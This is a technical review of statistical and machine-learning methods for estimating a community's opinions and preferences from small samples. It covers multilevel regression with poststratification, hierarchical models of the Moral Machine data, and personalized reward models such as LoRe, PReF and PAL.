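Multilevel regression with poststratification (MRP) combines partial pooling with census data to correct for differences between a local sample and its community, which partial pooling alone doesn't do. Political scientists use MRP to estimate opinion in American states or British constituencies from national polls, and Marbach (2026), in *Bounding MrP*, calls it the dominant method for this purpose.

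The modeller first fits a multilevel model to all the surveys together. It predicts each person's answer from characteristics such as age and education, plus an effect for the person's community, and it partially pools these effects. The modeller then uses the fitted model to predict the share saying yes in every cell of the target community, a cell being one combination of characteristics. Finally, the modeller weights each prediction by the cell's share of the population:

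θ_g = Σ π_c y_c

Here y_c is the prediction for cell c and π_c is the proportion of community g in that cell. The table shows an invented sample of 50 people, half of them young graduates.

| Cell | Said yes | Model's prediction | Share of community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50, no degree | 6 of 10 | 0.57 | 30% |
| Under 50, degree | 18 of 25 | 0.69 | 15% |
| 50 or over, no degree | 1 of 5 | 0.38 | 40% |
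| 50 or over, degree | 5 of 10 | 0.56 | 15% |

The raw average is 0.60, which mostly reflects the young graduates. Weighting the raw cell averages by the census shares gives 0.44, but that estimate relies heavily on the five older people without degrees, who represent 40% of the community. If one of them changed their answer, the estimate would move by eight points. MRP gives 0.51. It uses the answers of similar people elsewhere to raise the small cell's average from 0.20 to 0.38, and it barely changes the average of the largest cell.

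The last step requires the community's full cross-tabulation, which gives the number of people with each combination of characteristics. As Marbach explains, statistical agencies often withhold such tables for small areas to protect privacy, and censuses rarely record the characteristics that best predict opinion, such as party identification. A religious minority may not appear in the census.

Sometimes the agency publishes only separate totals for age and education. In this example, it would report that 45% of residents are under 50 and that 70% have no degree. Researchers can then assume that age and education are unrelated, or they can use raking, which starts from the relationship between the two in a national survey and adjusts the cells until they match the local totals. Raking assumes that this relationship is the same everywhere. Researchers also impute missing characteristics, for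 example by predicting party identification from age, gender and education.

Marbach instead computes the lowest and highest estimates that any cross-tabulation with the right totals could produce. In the invented example these are 0.50 and 0.52, because a degree raises the predicted share by similar amounts in both age groups. The range would be much wider if a degree raised support among the young and lowered it among the old. In a set of Swiss referendums, Marbach's ranges were narrow enough to distinguish cantons with higher support from those with lower support.

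None of this corrects for differences between respondents and their neighbours that the cells don't record. For example, if the older people without degrees who agreed to take part are unusually sociable, and sociable people answer differently, giving their answers more weight carries that difference into the estimate.

### The Moral Machine

The largest collection of moral judgments across countries comes from the Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars. A visitor sees a car whose brakes have failed and chooses between two outcomes, such as the death of three elderly pedestrians or of three passengers. Each session has 13 such cases. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

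The cases varied nine factors, including the number of lives on each side, whether the characters were human, their age, sex and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Because the site combined the factors at random, Awad and colleagues could estimate the effect of each one separately. Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of being spared was 0.49 higher for young characters than for old ones. None of the six visitors' personal characteristics they examined, such as gender, income and religiosity, reversed any preference.

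The 130 countries with at least 100 respondents were each described by their nine effects, and the most similar ones were repeatedly merged, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster is largely Latin American. This kind of procedure produces clusters even if countries vary smoothly, so the result doesn't show that most countries are close to one of three centres, as a clustered prior would assume.

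The number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125, an imbalance that partial pooling handles well. The bigger problem is that respondents were internet users who chose to visit the site, and only 27% of those who gave demographic details were women. Poststratification could correct the proportion of women, but not the differences between people who enjoy moral puzzles online and those who don't. A separate objection comes from Bigman and Gray (2020), who argue in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, based on studies with a revised format, that the apparent wish to treat lives unequally is a product of the site's trolley-style dilemmas.

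### Learning one person's values from eight answers

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) fitted a hierarchical model to the Moral Machine data. The model describes each outcome by 18 features, such as how many of the characters spared were old, female or doctors. Each person has a weight for every feature, and an outcome's value is the weighted sum of its features, as with the reward in the elder-care example. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of swerving from the values of the two outcomes.

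Eight choices can't determine 18 weights, so the model borrows from other people. It treats person i's weights as a draw from the distribution of their group:

w_i ~ Normal(w_g, Σ_g)

The group norm w_g is the average set of weights. The matrix Σ_g describes how much members' weights differ on each feature and which weights tend to go together. If people who place a high value on infants usually also place a high value on pregnant women, the model can use a person's choice about an infant to estimate both weights.

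Kim and colleagues drew samples of between 4 and 128 respondents from a set of 10,000. They fitted the hierarchical model to each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. They compared it with two simpler models that gave everybody the same weights and a third that fitted each person separately. The separate model got no better as the sample grew, because it doesn't use one person's answers to estimate another's weights. The hierarchical model improved steadily, although it was still fitted to only eight answers per person. Kim and colleagues plot the accuracies without giving numbers, so the study is better evidence that pooling helps than of how much it helps.

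The result also concerns only individuals. The test treated respondents from around the world as one group, and the prior centres the group norm on zero rather than on the norms of other groups. Pooling one country with others would require another level in the model, with country norms drawn from a common distribution. Researchers would then need to test the model on countries left out of the fitting to learn whether a small sample from a new country is enough.

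### Language models trained on survey results

Developers can also use many surveys at once by training a language model on them. They give the model a question and the name of a group, and train the probability it assigns to each answer option to match the share of the group that chose it. If the model has learned from its training text how communities differ, it may be able to predict the answers of a community that no survey has covered.

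In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this on entire countries. They trained seven models on 150 World Values Survey questions from 46 countries and tested them on eight African countries and 11 middle-income ones, with Nigeria and Morocco in both sets. The table gives results for Llama3-8B-Instruct in the African countries, on a similarity scale where 1 means the predicted and actual shares are identical.

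| | Questions used in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 0.650 | 0.589 |
| Trained, random country named | 0.826 | 0.751 |
| Trained, correct country named | 0.881 | 0.783 |

Training helped a great deal, but about three quarters of the improvement on familiar questions remained when the prompt named a randomly chosen country. The model had therefore mostly learned how people in general answer these questions. After training, its predictions also varied less between countries than the real answers did, like estimates that a hierarchical model has pulled too far towards the mean.

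The natural benchmark for an unsurveyed country is the average of the surveyed ones, which is what partial pooling gives when there are no local answers or predictors. Cao and colleagues report a similarity of only 0.509 for this average in the African countries. Yet a language model given the wrong country scored 0.826, and an average of 46 countries should do about as well. Until someone explains this discrepancy, it is unclear how much the language model improves on simple pooling.

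In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained models on survey answers from 22 US groups, defined by characteristics such as race, religion and party, and tested them on other surveys. Their dataset, SubPOP, contains 3,362 questions and about 70,000 pairs of a group and its answer shares. Training reduced Llama-3-70B's average distance between predicted and real answer shares on OpinionQA from 0.138 to 0.094. Guessing that every answer is equally popular gives 0.178, while resampling the human respondents gives 0.031, which is roughly the best a model could do.

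The improvement was nearly as large for groups not named in the training data. With the smaller Llama-2-7B, training closed an average of 47% of the gap to the human limit for the 22 training groups and 45% for four age groups that were not among them. These age groups are an easier test than a new community, though. People over 65 are also Republicans, Protestants or college graduates, so their answers had already contributed to the training data under other labels.

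Matching the most common answer can also make a model understate how much people disagree. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, trained models to predict individual World Values Survey respondents in 12 countries and tested them on new questions from the same countries. The best one predicted 57.9% of answers correctly, up from 49.7% before training. Always giving the most common answer to each question would have been right 52.6% of the time. But the model's answers had only half the spread of the real ones overall, and only 11% of the real spread in Nigeria.

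Without such training, language models seem to be poor substitutes for even simple statistics. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compares four prompted models with a table of typical answers for each demographic group. None of the four beat the table on an American survey, and all did clearly worse on the World Values Survey.

A language model's predictions can still be useful inside a hierarchical model, as one more group-level predictor. After completing the planned comparisons in the Korean study, Kim added the usage rates that Gemini predicted for each group and estimated their weight from the survey data. With 50 respondents, the error for left-out groups fell from 11.1 to 8.3 points. Predictions from another language model, EXAONE, reduced it only to 10.3, whereas Kim reached 9.9 without any language model by modelling age and sex more carefully. When Kim instead used EXAONE's predictions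 as the starting estimate for each group, the error for left-out groups stayed at 14.4 points however many people from other groups answered, because their answers could not correct it.

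## Shared reward features with local weights

The hierarchical model of the Moral Machine data could estimate a person's values from eight choices because the researchers had already listed the 18 features for it to weigh. Nobody has such a list for a chat assistant's replies, which people may like for their tone, their politics or something they couldn't name. Several research groups therefore learn the features from the comparisons themselves. They write the reward that person i gives to reply y to prompt x as

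r_i(x, y) = w_i · R(x, y) = w_i1 R_1(x, y) + … + w_iB R_B(x, y)

Reward factorization uses reward features R_1 to R_B, which everyone shares, and a set of weights w_i for each person i. A developer learns the features once from many people and then freezes them. Adapting the model to a new person requires finding only that person's B weights, often fewer than 50.

The idea comes from recommender systems. Film ratings can be arranged in a table with a row for each person and a column for each film. If a few underlying tastes explain the ratings, a few known ratings are enough to fill in a new person's row. Chat replies are too numerous to have a column each, so the features must be functions that can score any text. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) starts from an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model computes for each prompt and reply. Each feature is a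 weighted sum of those numbers, so ten features need 40,960 shared parameters.

### Learning the features, then the weights

The training data must record who made each comparison. Training adjusts the features and everybody's weights together to minimise

Σ_i (1/n_i) Σ log(1 + exp(−w_i · [R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)]))

where y⁺ is the reply person i chose, y⁻ the one they rejected and n_i the number of comparisons they made. The logarithm is the Bradley-Terry loss from earlier sections. Dividing by n_i stops the most prolific annotators from dominating.

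For a new person, R stays fixed and the local step minimises the same loss over w alone. This is logistic regression on the differences between the two replies' features. The problem is convex, so an optimiser can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

The joint step has no such guarantee, because it multiplies unknown features by unknown weights. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* that their results varied widely with the random starting values. Their method, PReF, arranges the choices in a table with a row for each person and a column for each comparison. It takes its starting values from a singular value decomposition of this table, which finds the few patterns that best reproduce it.

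The learned features also have no fixed meaning. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that many combinations of features and weights make identical predictions. In the elder-care example, the target community's weights were 0.5 for autonomy and 1.2 for family duty. Training might instead produce one feature equal to autonomy plus family duty and another equal to autonomy minus family duty. Weights of 0.85 and −0.35 on these would give the same rewards. Comparing weights from two separately trained models is therefore meaningless, and inferring a community's values from its weights is risky. A community that differs only in its weight on family duty would differ in both new weights, so the correction may not be sparse enough for a lasso.

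### A fit by hand

Suppose training has produced two features that happen to track autonomy and family duty, each on a scale from 0 to 2. As in LoRe, the local weights can't be negative and must sum to one, so if the weight on autonomy is a, the weight on family duty is 1 − a. A local respondent makes four choices.

| Chosen advice | Rejected advice | Autonomy difference | Family duty difference | Reward gap |
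|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move in with her daughter | Stay alone in her flat | −2 | +2 | 2 − 4a |
| Hire a carer for her flat | Let her son move in and take charge | +2 | −1 | 3a − 1 |
| Move in with her daughter | Rent a sheltered flat | −1 | +2 | 2 − 3a |
| Stay put, with daily visits from her daughter | Go into a care home | +1 | +1 | 1 |

The fourth choice doesn't affect the fit, because its gap is 1 for every value of a. The four losses sum to 1.88 at a = 0, 1.70 at a = 0.25, 1.95 at a = 0.5 and 3.88 at a = 1. The minimum is at a = 0.24, so the fitted weights are 0.24 and 0.76. With these weights, the model predicts with probability 0.74 that this respondent prefers the move to the daughter's home over staying alone. The four answers are weak evidence for these weights, though, since they are only about 1.3 times as probable under them as under equal weights.

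Without the rule that weights sum to one, this fit has no finite solution. Weights of 4 and 6 rank all four pairs correctly, weights of 40 and 60 make the same choices more probable, and scaling the weights up further always raises the probability again. PReF avoids this by adding a penalty of β/2 times the sum of the squared weights. With β = 1, the weights are 0.39 and 0.80, and the probability is 0.69.

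That penalty pulls the weights towards zero, which would mean indifference between all replies. When adapting a source model, it is usually better to pull them towards the source population's average. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) does this by writing each person's weights as the population average plus a deviation and applying a ridge penalty to the deviation. This is the same two-stage correction as before, but applied to a handful of numbers instead of thousands. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) learns the features and a common starting point for the weights together, choosing both so that a few steps of fitting on a new user's answers work well.

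### How the versions differ

LoRe, PReF and the reward-feature model of Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, are essentially the same model, which three groups proposed at about the same time. They differ mainly in how they train the features and restrict the weights. Barreto and colleagues train an entire language model, Gemma 1.1 2B, to output the features and put no restriction on the local weights, so a person can dislike what a feature measures. (LoRe's weights can't be negative, and a later section takes up what that rules out.)

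To control how much people disagreed, Barreto and colleagues simulated them. Each simulated person liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of a reply, such as its length or its number of adverbs. The researchers did not give the model these properties, so it had to learn its own features. With 32 learned features and ten comparisons from each of 500 new simulated people, it predicted about 70% of their choices on new pairs of replies.

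They also learned features from the same comparisons without telling the model who had made them, and then refitted only the last layer for each new person. This did no better than not adapting at all. A model that has only ever had to predict the average opinion may lose the information needed to predict disagreement, and refitting its last layer won't bring that information back. (Their theoretical bound likewise depends on how many people supplied the training data, and not just on how many comparisons they made.)

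Another of their experiments comes closer to adapting to a community. They used existing reward models as the raters, eight for one dataset and ten for another, and held out one at a time. Each had been trained on many people's choices, so it represented the average opinion of a group. After adapting to the held-out rater with 50 comparisons, the reward-feature model matched or beat the unadapted model in most cases. But the researchers had removed every comparison on which two or fewer raters disagreed with the majority, which made the groups appear to disagree more than they did.

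PReF's main addition is a way to choose the questions. It finds the combination of weights whose estimate is most uncertain and generates two replies that differ along that combination. Suppose a new user has answered several questions that trade autonomy equally against family duty. The answers constrain the difference between the two weights but not their sum, so one reply in the next pair should score higher than the other on both. In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 chosen at random.

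Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF mostly on users simulated by language models. They used PRISM's prompts and participants, but each prompt normally has only one judge, so they used a language model to add judgments until each prompt had 50. On these data, with 40 answers per new user, using more than about six features brought little further gain.

They also recruited 28 volunteers and fitted each one's weights to 15 comparisons. Each volunteer then saw 15 more pairs of replies, each containing GPT-4o's default reply and a version adapted to that volunteer. The volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time, with a 95% interval from 57% to 77%. Some of that preference may be for changes that all the volunteers would have liked.

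#### Ideal points

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead gives each person an ideal point, and the closer a reply is to that point, the higher its reward. This can represent a preference for a moderate amount of something. Suppose v measures how much a plan involves the family in an elderly parent's care, from 0 to 10. Someone whose ideal is 6 prefers a plan at 5 to plans at 2 and at 10. A weighted score on v alone would always favour one end of the scale.

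PAL has to learn ideal points from few answers, so it builds each one from K shared prototypes:

a_i = w_i1 p_1 + … + w_iK p_K

The prototypes and the map that places replies in the space are shared, and only the K weights are local. The weights can't be negative and must sum to one, so a community's ideal point is a weighted average of the prototypes. With prototypes at 2 and 10, equal weights put the ideal point at 6. No weights fit a community whose ideal lies outside the range the prototypes span, such as at 0.

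In the simplest case, PAL is close to the other methods. The reward is −(v − a)², or −v² + 2av − a². The last term is the same for every reply, so it drops out of any comparison. With the two prototypes above, 2av equals w_1 × 4v + w_2 × 20v. The remaining reward is therefore a weighted sum of two features, plus a term, −v², that has the same weight for everyone. A second version of PAL replaces the prototype points with functions of the prompt, and Bose and colleagues show that this version is a special case of their factorization.

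Chen and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons a new user must supply grows with K and not with the size of the embedding, provided the shared part has been learned from enough other people. Their bound requires on the order of the square of the embedding's size, or about 17 million people for 4,096 numbers, but experiments have worked with far fewer. In a version of a Reddit summarisation dataset where most users want longer summaries and a minority want shorter ones, PAL needed only two prototypes. With ten comparisons per new user, it predicted 91.6% of choices, against 55.4% for a single unadapted model. But the dataset's creators had set the preferences by length, so a few answers were enough to show which group a user belonged to.

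#### Features without annotator identities

Many datasets don't record who made each choice, often to protect annotators' privacy. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra et al., 2026) proposes a method for such data called P3L. For each comparison, P3L subtracts the embedding of the rejected option from that of the chosen one. It then applies principal component analysis to find the directions along which these differences vary most. It uses these directions as the shared features and keeps each one in both orientations, because some people want more of a feature and others want less.

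P3L computes the local weights from a formula instead of searching for the best fit. For each direction, it takes the average log-probability that the direction alone gives to the new user's choices, exponentiates it, and scales the results to sum to one. If autonomy and family duty were the directions, the four choices in the table above would give net weights of 0 and 0.24. Because the formula uses an average, a hundred times as many answers in the same proportions would give the same weights. More answers make the weights less noisy but don't bring them closer to the best-fitting weights.

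Kalra and colleagues tested P3L on simulated users of robots and vehicles, not on opinions. When each of four users wanted a robot arm to reach a different target, P3L predicted 93.5% of choices after 60 answers from each user, compared with 54.7% for one shared model. Supplying annotator identities made no difference in this task. In a harder kitchen task, with 180 answers from each user, accuracy was 72.2% without identities and 78.4% with them. Identities could matter more for preferences about chat replies, because the directions along which choices vary most may reflect what everybody likes, or the kinds of replies on offer, rather than what people disagree about.

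| Method | What everyone shares | What is fitted locally | Restriction on the local weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | Weighted sums of a frozen embedding | B weights, with B between 2 and 50 | Nonnegative, sum to one |
| Reward-feature model | Features from a fully trained language model | d weights, 32 in the main comparisons | None |
| PReF | Features from a trained language model | J weights, about 6 on PRISM | Penalty on large weights |
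| PAL | A map of replies and K prototypes | K weights, 2 in the Reddit test | Nonnegative, sum to one |
| P3L | An encoder and its principal components | Weights on 2 to 10 components | Positive for each orientation, sum to one |

### LoRe's results

Bose and colleagues compared LoRe with PAL, a single shared model and Variational Preference Learning (VPL). The shared model was one weighted sum of the same embedding, fitted to all users' choices. In VPL, a neural network condenses a user's answers into a code that the reward model takes as input.

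The PRISM experiment used the 1,286 participants with at least six conversations, split at random into 643 whose data trained the features and 643 new users. Half of each person's data was used for fitting and half for testing, which left an average of 3.9 examples for fitting a new user's weights. The other real dataset again consisted of Reddit summaries, but with the annotators' own choices. It had only 40 workers, 20 of whom were treated as new users with 50 examples each. The table gives the percentage of new users' choices that each method predicted correctly, averaged over 20 random splits.

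| | PRISM | Reddit, 100 examples per training worker | Reddit, 150 examples per training worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 57.3 | 57.3 | 57.3 |
| One shared model | 61.0 | 60.0 | 64.3 |
| VPL | 58.2 | 62.1 | 62.7 |
| PAL | 59.0 | 64.9 | 63.8 |
| LoRe | **71.0** | **66.2** | **66.7** |

LoRe scored highest in every column, but the new users were drawn at random from the same pool as the others, so this did not test adaptation to a new community. On Reddit, its lead over the shared model fell from 6.2 points to 2.4 when each training worker supplied 150 examples instead of 100. The shared model had evidently been short of data, and part of LoRe's apparent gain from adapting to individuals came from using scarce data better.

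The ten-point gain on PRISM is harder to interpret because fewer than four examples per person seem very few for fitting several weights. If every new user had received the average of the training users' weights, LoRe would have reduced to one weighted sum of the embedding, the same kind of model as the shared baseline. Bose and colleagues' tables don't include results for these average weights, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the new users' own answers.

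*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* makes that comparison on the Community Alignment dataset, with discouraging results. The unadapted reward model predicted 64.0% of choices. LoRe scored 3.2 points lower, apparently because its features had memorised the training pairs, and with a single feature it nearly matched the unadapted model. The paper's own method scored 3.0 points higher than the unadapted model, but the whole gain came from the average weights. Fitting a new user's deviation from that average never improved accuracy, and with five answers it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

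LoRe also did well on 1,000 new simulated users, with nine examples each. It predicted 93.3% of choices when the users differed most, compared with 86.4% for a shared model, and 96.1% when they differed least, compared with 93.1%. But each simulated user's reward was a weighted sum of ten existing reward models' scores, which is the form LoRe assumes. The simulation shows that the fitting works when this assumption holds. The evidence from PRISM and Community Alignment conflicts on whether it holds for people.

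### From one person's weights to a community's

All these methods were designed for individuals. The simplest way to adapt one to a community is to pool the local sample and fit a single weight vector to it, as if one person had made all the comparisons. As before, dividing each person's loss by their number of answers keeps people who answered more from counting more.

Pooling a community's comparisons makes the fit far more reliable than it is for one person. Under the assumptions of the earlier example with 100 features, a model fitted to 200 local comparisons alone had a total squared error of at least 2.0. With six shared features, that lower bound falls to 6 × 4/200, or 0.12. However, a community's weights may differ less from the population average than one person's do, because individual differences partly cancel when people are averaged, and a smaller difference is harder to detect.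 Five answers from one user weren't enough to improve on average weights, but that result doesn't show whether 200 answers from a community would be.

A single weight vector represents disagreement between people as indecision within each person. Suppose half of a community has a reward gap of 3 in favour of a parent moving in with her daughter, and the other half has a gap of 0. The first half chooses the move with probability 0.95 and the second with probability 0.50, so the overall share choosing it is 73%. One weight vector can reproduce that share with a gap of 0.98. In another dilemma where every feature difference is twice as large, the true share rises only to 75%, because half of the community is still indifferent. The single vector's gap doubles, so it predicts 88%.

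A distribution of weights avoids this error. The modeller describes the community with an average weight vector and a covariance matrix, as in the hierarchical model of the Moral Machine data. The predicted share for an option is then the average of the Bradley-Terry probabilities over that distribution. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) instead learns LoRe-type features and a separate weight vector for each annotator, and treats the annotators as potential members of a jury whose composition can be changed later.

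The distribution takes more data to estimate because, with six features, it has six averages and 21 variances and covariances, or 27 numbers instead of six. A modeller with a small local sample could reuse the source population's covariance matrix and fit only the averages locally. This assumes that members of the target community disagree with one another about as much, and in the same ways, as people in the source population do.

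If the modeller fitted each local respondent separately and took the spread of the results, the community would look more divided than it is, because noise in the estimates adds to the spread. The modeller can correct for this by first subtracting the variance due to noise, as with the averages from past surveys.

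## Adapting large reward models: fine-tuning, probes and examples in context

Reward factorization freezes the shared features and fits a few weights to the local sample. Many reward models are language models with billions of weights, and a modeller can also adapt these in other ways. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. Probing keeps them fixed and fits a small classifier to the numbers the model computes from its input. Context conditioning fits nothing to the local answers and instead adds them to the model's input. Earlier training on other people's answers determines how the model uses them.

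### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning starts from the source weights and continues training on local comparisons. As in the two-stage method, this adds a correction to the source model, but the correction has as many entries as the model has weights. Developers usually keep it small by taking few, small training steps instead of adding a penalty. Many also use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which limits the change in a weight matrix to a product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, this cuts the adjustable numbers from 16.8 million to 131,072. A few hundred comparisons can't determine that many numbers either, so the result depends heavily on what the source model has learned.

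*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) presents a source model meant to need little fine-tuning data. It is a language model that reads a prompt and two replies and outputs the letter A or B. It first learns to write pairs of replies to prompts, without preference labels, and then learns to predict preferences from general labelled data. Models that output a letter carry over better to unfamiliar data than models that output a score. When Wang and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model of each kind on the same comparisons, the score model did better on similar data (69.3% against 66.8%), but the letter model did better on a separate benchmark (80.0% against 74.1%).

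GRAM performed well on two new tasks, judging summaries and judging whether replies are harmless, after fine-tuning on 1,000 to 3,000 labelled pairs per task. With 3,000 pairs of summaries, its accuracy was 75.6%, compared with 77.8% for a reward model trained on all 92,000 available pairs.

The unlabelled text used in the reply-writing stage also affected accuracy. With 5,000 labelled pairs of summaries, a model that skipped this stage was 56.5% accurate. Accuracy was 67.4% when the stage included no summaries and 74.7% when it included only summaries. Unlabelled replies about local subjects might help similarly, though nobody tested this.

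Both GRAM experiments adapted the model to tasks rather than communities. Neither involved two groups who judged the same replies differently, so the 3,000 pairs don't show how many a preference shift would take. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) does fine-tune for communities. Its method weights the training data so that no subcommunity dominates, and was tested in seven countries with PRISM and GlobalOpinionQA. In the best case, it improved the reward model for a minority by 7 points over the baseline.

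### Probing and label propagation

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, fitted to predict something about the text. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, use a probe to turn a small local sample into a large training set:

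1. People in the target community choose between two replies to each of 100 to 500 prompts.
2. A language model reads every prompt and reply, and the modeller records the activations at the last word fragment, from layers just past the middle. A logistic regression on these activations learns to tell chosen replies from rejected ones.
3. The probe scores both replies in each of up to 50,000 unlabelled pairs and marks the higher-scoring one as preferred.
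4. The modeller trains the language model on these machine-labelled pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO) or a similar method.

Step 3 depends only on the difference between the two replies' activations. The probe therefore acts as a reward that is a weighted sum of frozen features, like a single LoRe feature fitted only to local data.

The choice of language model may matter more for a minority than for the majority. Galatolo and Beloucif found that chosen and rejected replies in PRISM had clearly different average activations in a model that had only been pretrained. The difference was much smaller or absent in the released version, which developers had also trained to follow mainstream preferences. Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that models trained this way are poor judges for other populations.

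#### What 500 labels are worth

The main tests used three general datasets. People chose the preferred replies in HH-RLHF, a collection of comparisons between assistant replies, while language models supplied the labels in Nectar and UltraFeedback. With 500 labels, the probe picked the preferred reply in 58 to 62% of HH-RLHF pairs. Two annotators agree on only about 63% of these pairs, but that doesn't show that the probe is close to the best possible accuracy, although Galatolo and Beloucif infer that it is. If opinion splits in the same proportion on every pair, 63% agreement means that each annotator picks the majority's reply about 75% of the time, so a perfect model could reach about 75%.

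The next table compares a language model trained on probe labels with one trained on human labels, both using DPO on the HH-RLHF dataset. The probe was always trained on 500 labels. Another language model judged the two models' responses. Each entry is the percentage of prompts on which the judge preferred the model trained on probe labels, minus the percentage on which it preferred the other.

| Language model | 500 human labels | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
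|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | +18.4 | +6.0 | −21.0 | −21.2 | −34.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.4 | −6.4 | −26.4 | −39.4 | −43.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +11.0 | +6.0 | −17.6 | −35.6 | −27.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +3.4 | +6.0 | −13.0 | −32.0 | −36.8 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | −2.8 | +2.2 | −32.2 | −46.8 | −46.0 |

For most models, 500 labels used with the probe were about as useful as 1,000 to 2,500 without it. This gain is useful but much smaller than the one Galatolo and Beloucif emphasise. They say the method stays competitive with models trained on 50 to 100 times as many labels. Across all three datasets, the model trained on the probe's labels beat the one trained on the full set of original labels in only one of 45 comparisons that used DPO or two of its variants, CPO and KTO.

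The probe-labelled model did better with IPO, a variant that aims for a fixed gap between the two replies instead of an ever larger one, and won eight of 15 comparisons with the model trained on the original labels. But with IPO on Nectar and UltraFeedback, a model trained on random labels beat the probe-labelled model all ten times, so a win over the original labels is poor evidence that the probe's labels are good.

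Four people also judged 250 pairs of replies, about 42 for each of six comparisons. They confirmed that DPO with probe labels loses to DPO with 50,000 human labels. But for Llama 3.2 3B trained with IPO, they preferred the probe-labelled model in both comparisons, while the automatic judge had preferred the other model each time.

One test involved a loosely defined community, PRISM participants from Africa aged 18 to 24. Galatolo and Beloucif fitted a probe to 500 of the group's labels and used it to label about 27,000 PRISM pairs. They then compared a model trained on the probe's labels with one trained on all the labels the group had supplied. In six of eight comparisons, the model trained on the probe's labels wrote replies more similar to those in the group's data. The similarity score mostly measures style, and nobody from the group judged the replies.

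#### How a probe's errors spread

Suppose a probe gets 40% of its labels wrong at random. A reply that 90% of people prefer would then be labeled "preferred" 58% of the time. That majority is smaller but in the same direction, and with 50,000 pairs the noise largely averages out.

A probe's errors are systematic, because similar replies have similar activations and get similar scores. In the elder-care example, suppose the replies that recommend moving in with family happened to be longer in the local sample. The probe may learn to favour length. If it does, it will mark long replies as preferred throughout the large corpus, and the language model will learn to write long replies. Adding more unlabelled pairs only makes the language model reproduce this error more closely. On Nectar, the probe's errors did tend to involve replies of different lengths. Likewise, if the 500 labels come mostly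 from a community's more vocal members, the labels across the whole corpus will reflect those members' views.

Propagation also hides disagreement. If two thirds of a community prefer option B, a good probe will score B higher every time, so the language model trains on data in which everybody seems to prefer B.

Keeping only the labels the probe was most confident about helped little. Label smoothing, which treats every label as having a fixed chance of being wrong, helped more. With label smoothing, the smallest model trained with DPO lost to the model trained on 50,000 human labels on 33% of prompts, down from 63%. Most of this drop came from more ties, as wins rose only from 17% to 25%.

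### Examples in context

The simplest form of context conditioning, putting local answers into a language model's prompt, often works badly. When Zhao and colleagues added a group's answers to the prompt, predictions for American groups were worse than with no information about the group. In *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025), eight examples in the prompt lowered one model's accuracy on a general benchmark from 57.9% to 50.7% and raised another's from 72.0% to 74.6%. Inserting the averaged activations from up to 130 examples into selected parts of each model raised accuracy to 68.8% and 77.2%, respectively. Those examples showed general criteria such as safety and sound reasoning, not a community's preferences.

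#### Training a model to use a new group's answers

Zhao and colleagues' own method, Group Preference Optimization, adds a small transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models, and trains it to predict a group's answers to some questions from its answers to a few others. A frozen language model first converts each question, paired with one of its possible answers, into an embedding. Each round of training randomly picks one group and randomly splits its questions into a context set and a target set. The transformer receives the share of the group that chose each answer to the context questions and predicts these shares for the target questions. Training then adjusts the transformer to assign higher probability to the true shares.

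Because the size of the context set varies during training, the trained transformer can use however many answers a new group supplies. It ignores their order. In effect, it learns from examples how much weight to give a few local answers, while a hierarchical model calculates that weight from an explicit distribution.

In 2023, Zhao and colleagues tested the method on 22 American demographic groups and 14 countries. They trained it on 40%, 60% or 80% of the groups and tested it on the rest, with 15 or 20 context questions. Its predicted answer shares matched the actual ones 7.1% better than the best alternative's for the American groups and 8.4% better for the countries. The best alternative was usually a language model fine-tuned to use context answers, which took about 4.7 times as long to train.

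These tests left out whole groups, as a test of adaptation to a new community should. The American groups overlap, however, which makes the test easier, as with Suh and colleagues' age groups. The tests also didn't compare the method with the average of the training groups' answers, so it is unclear how much the context contributed. Each of the 15 context questions also comes with the share of the whole group that gave each answer, and collecting those shares from 100 people would take 1,500 local answers.

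#### Compressing the answers into a code

Variational preference learning (VPL), one of the methods Bose and colleagues compared with LoRe, comes from *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024). Its encoder, the network that reads a person's comparisons, outputs a mean and variance for each number in the person's code. The reward model then scores replies using a code drawn from that distribution. Training maximises

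(average log-probability of the person's choices) − β × (divergence of the code's distribution from a standard normal)

The divergence term pulls everyone's code towards a common centre, much as partial pooling pulls estimates towards a mean. If β is too large, the codes stay at the centre and the model predicts the same rewards for everyone.

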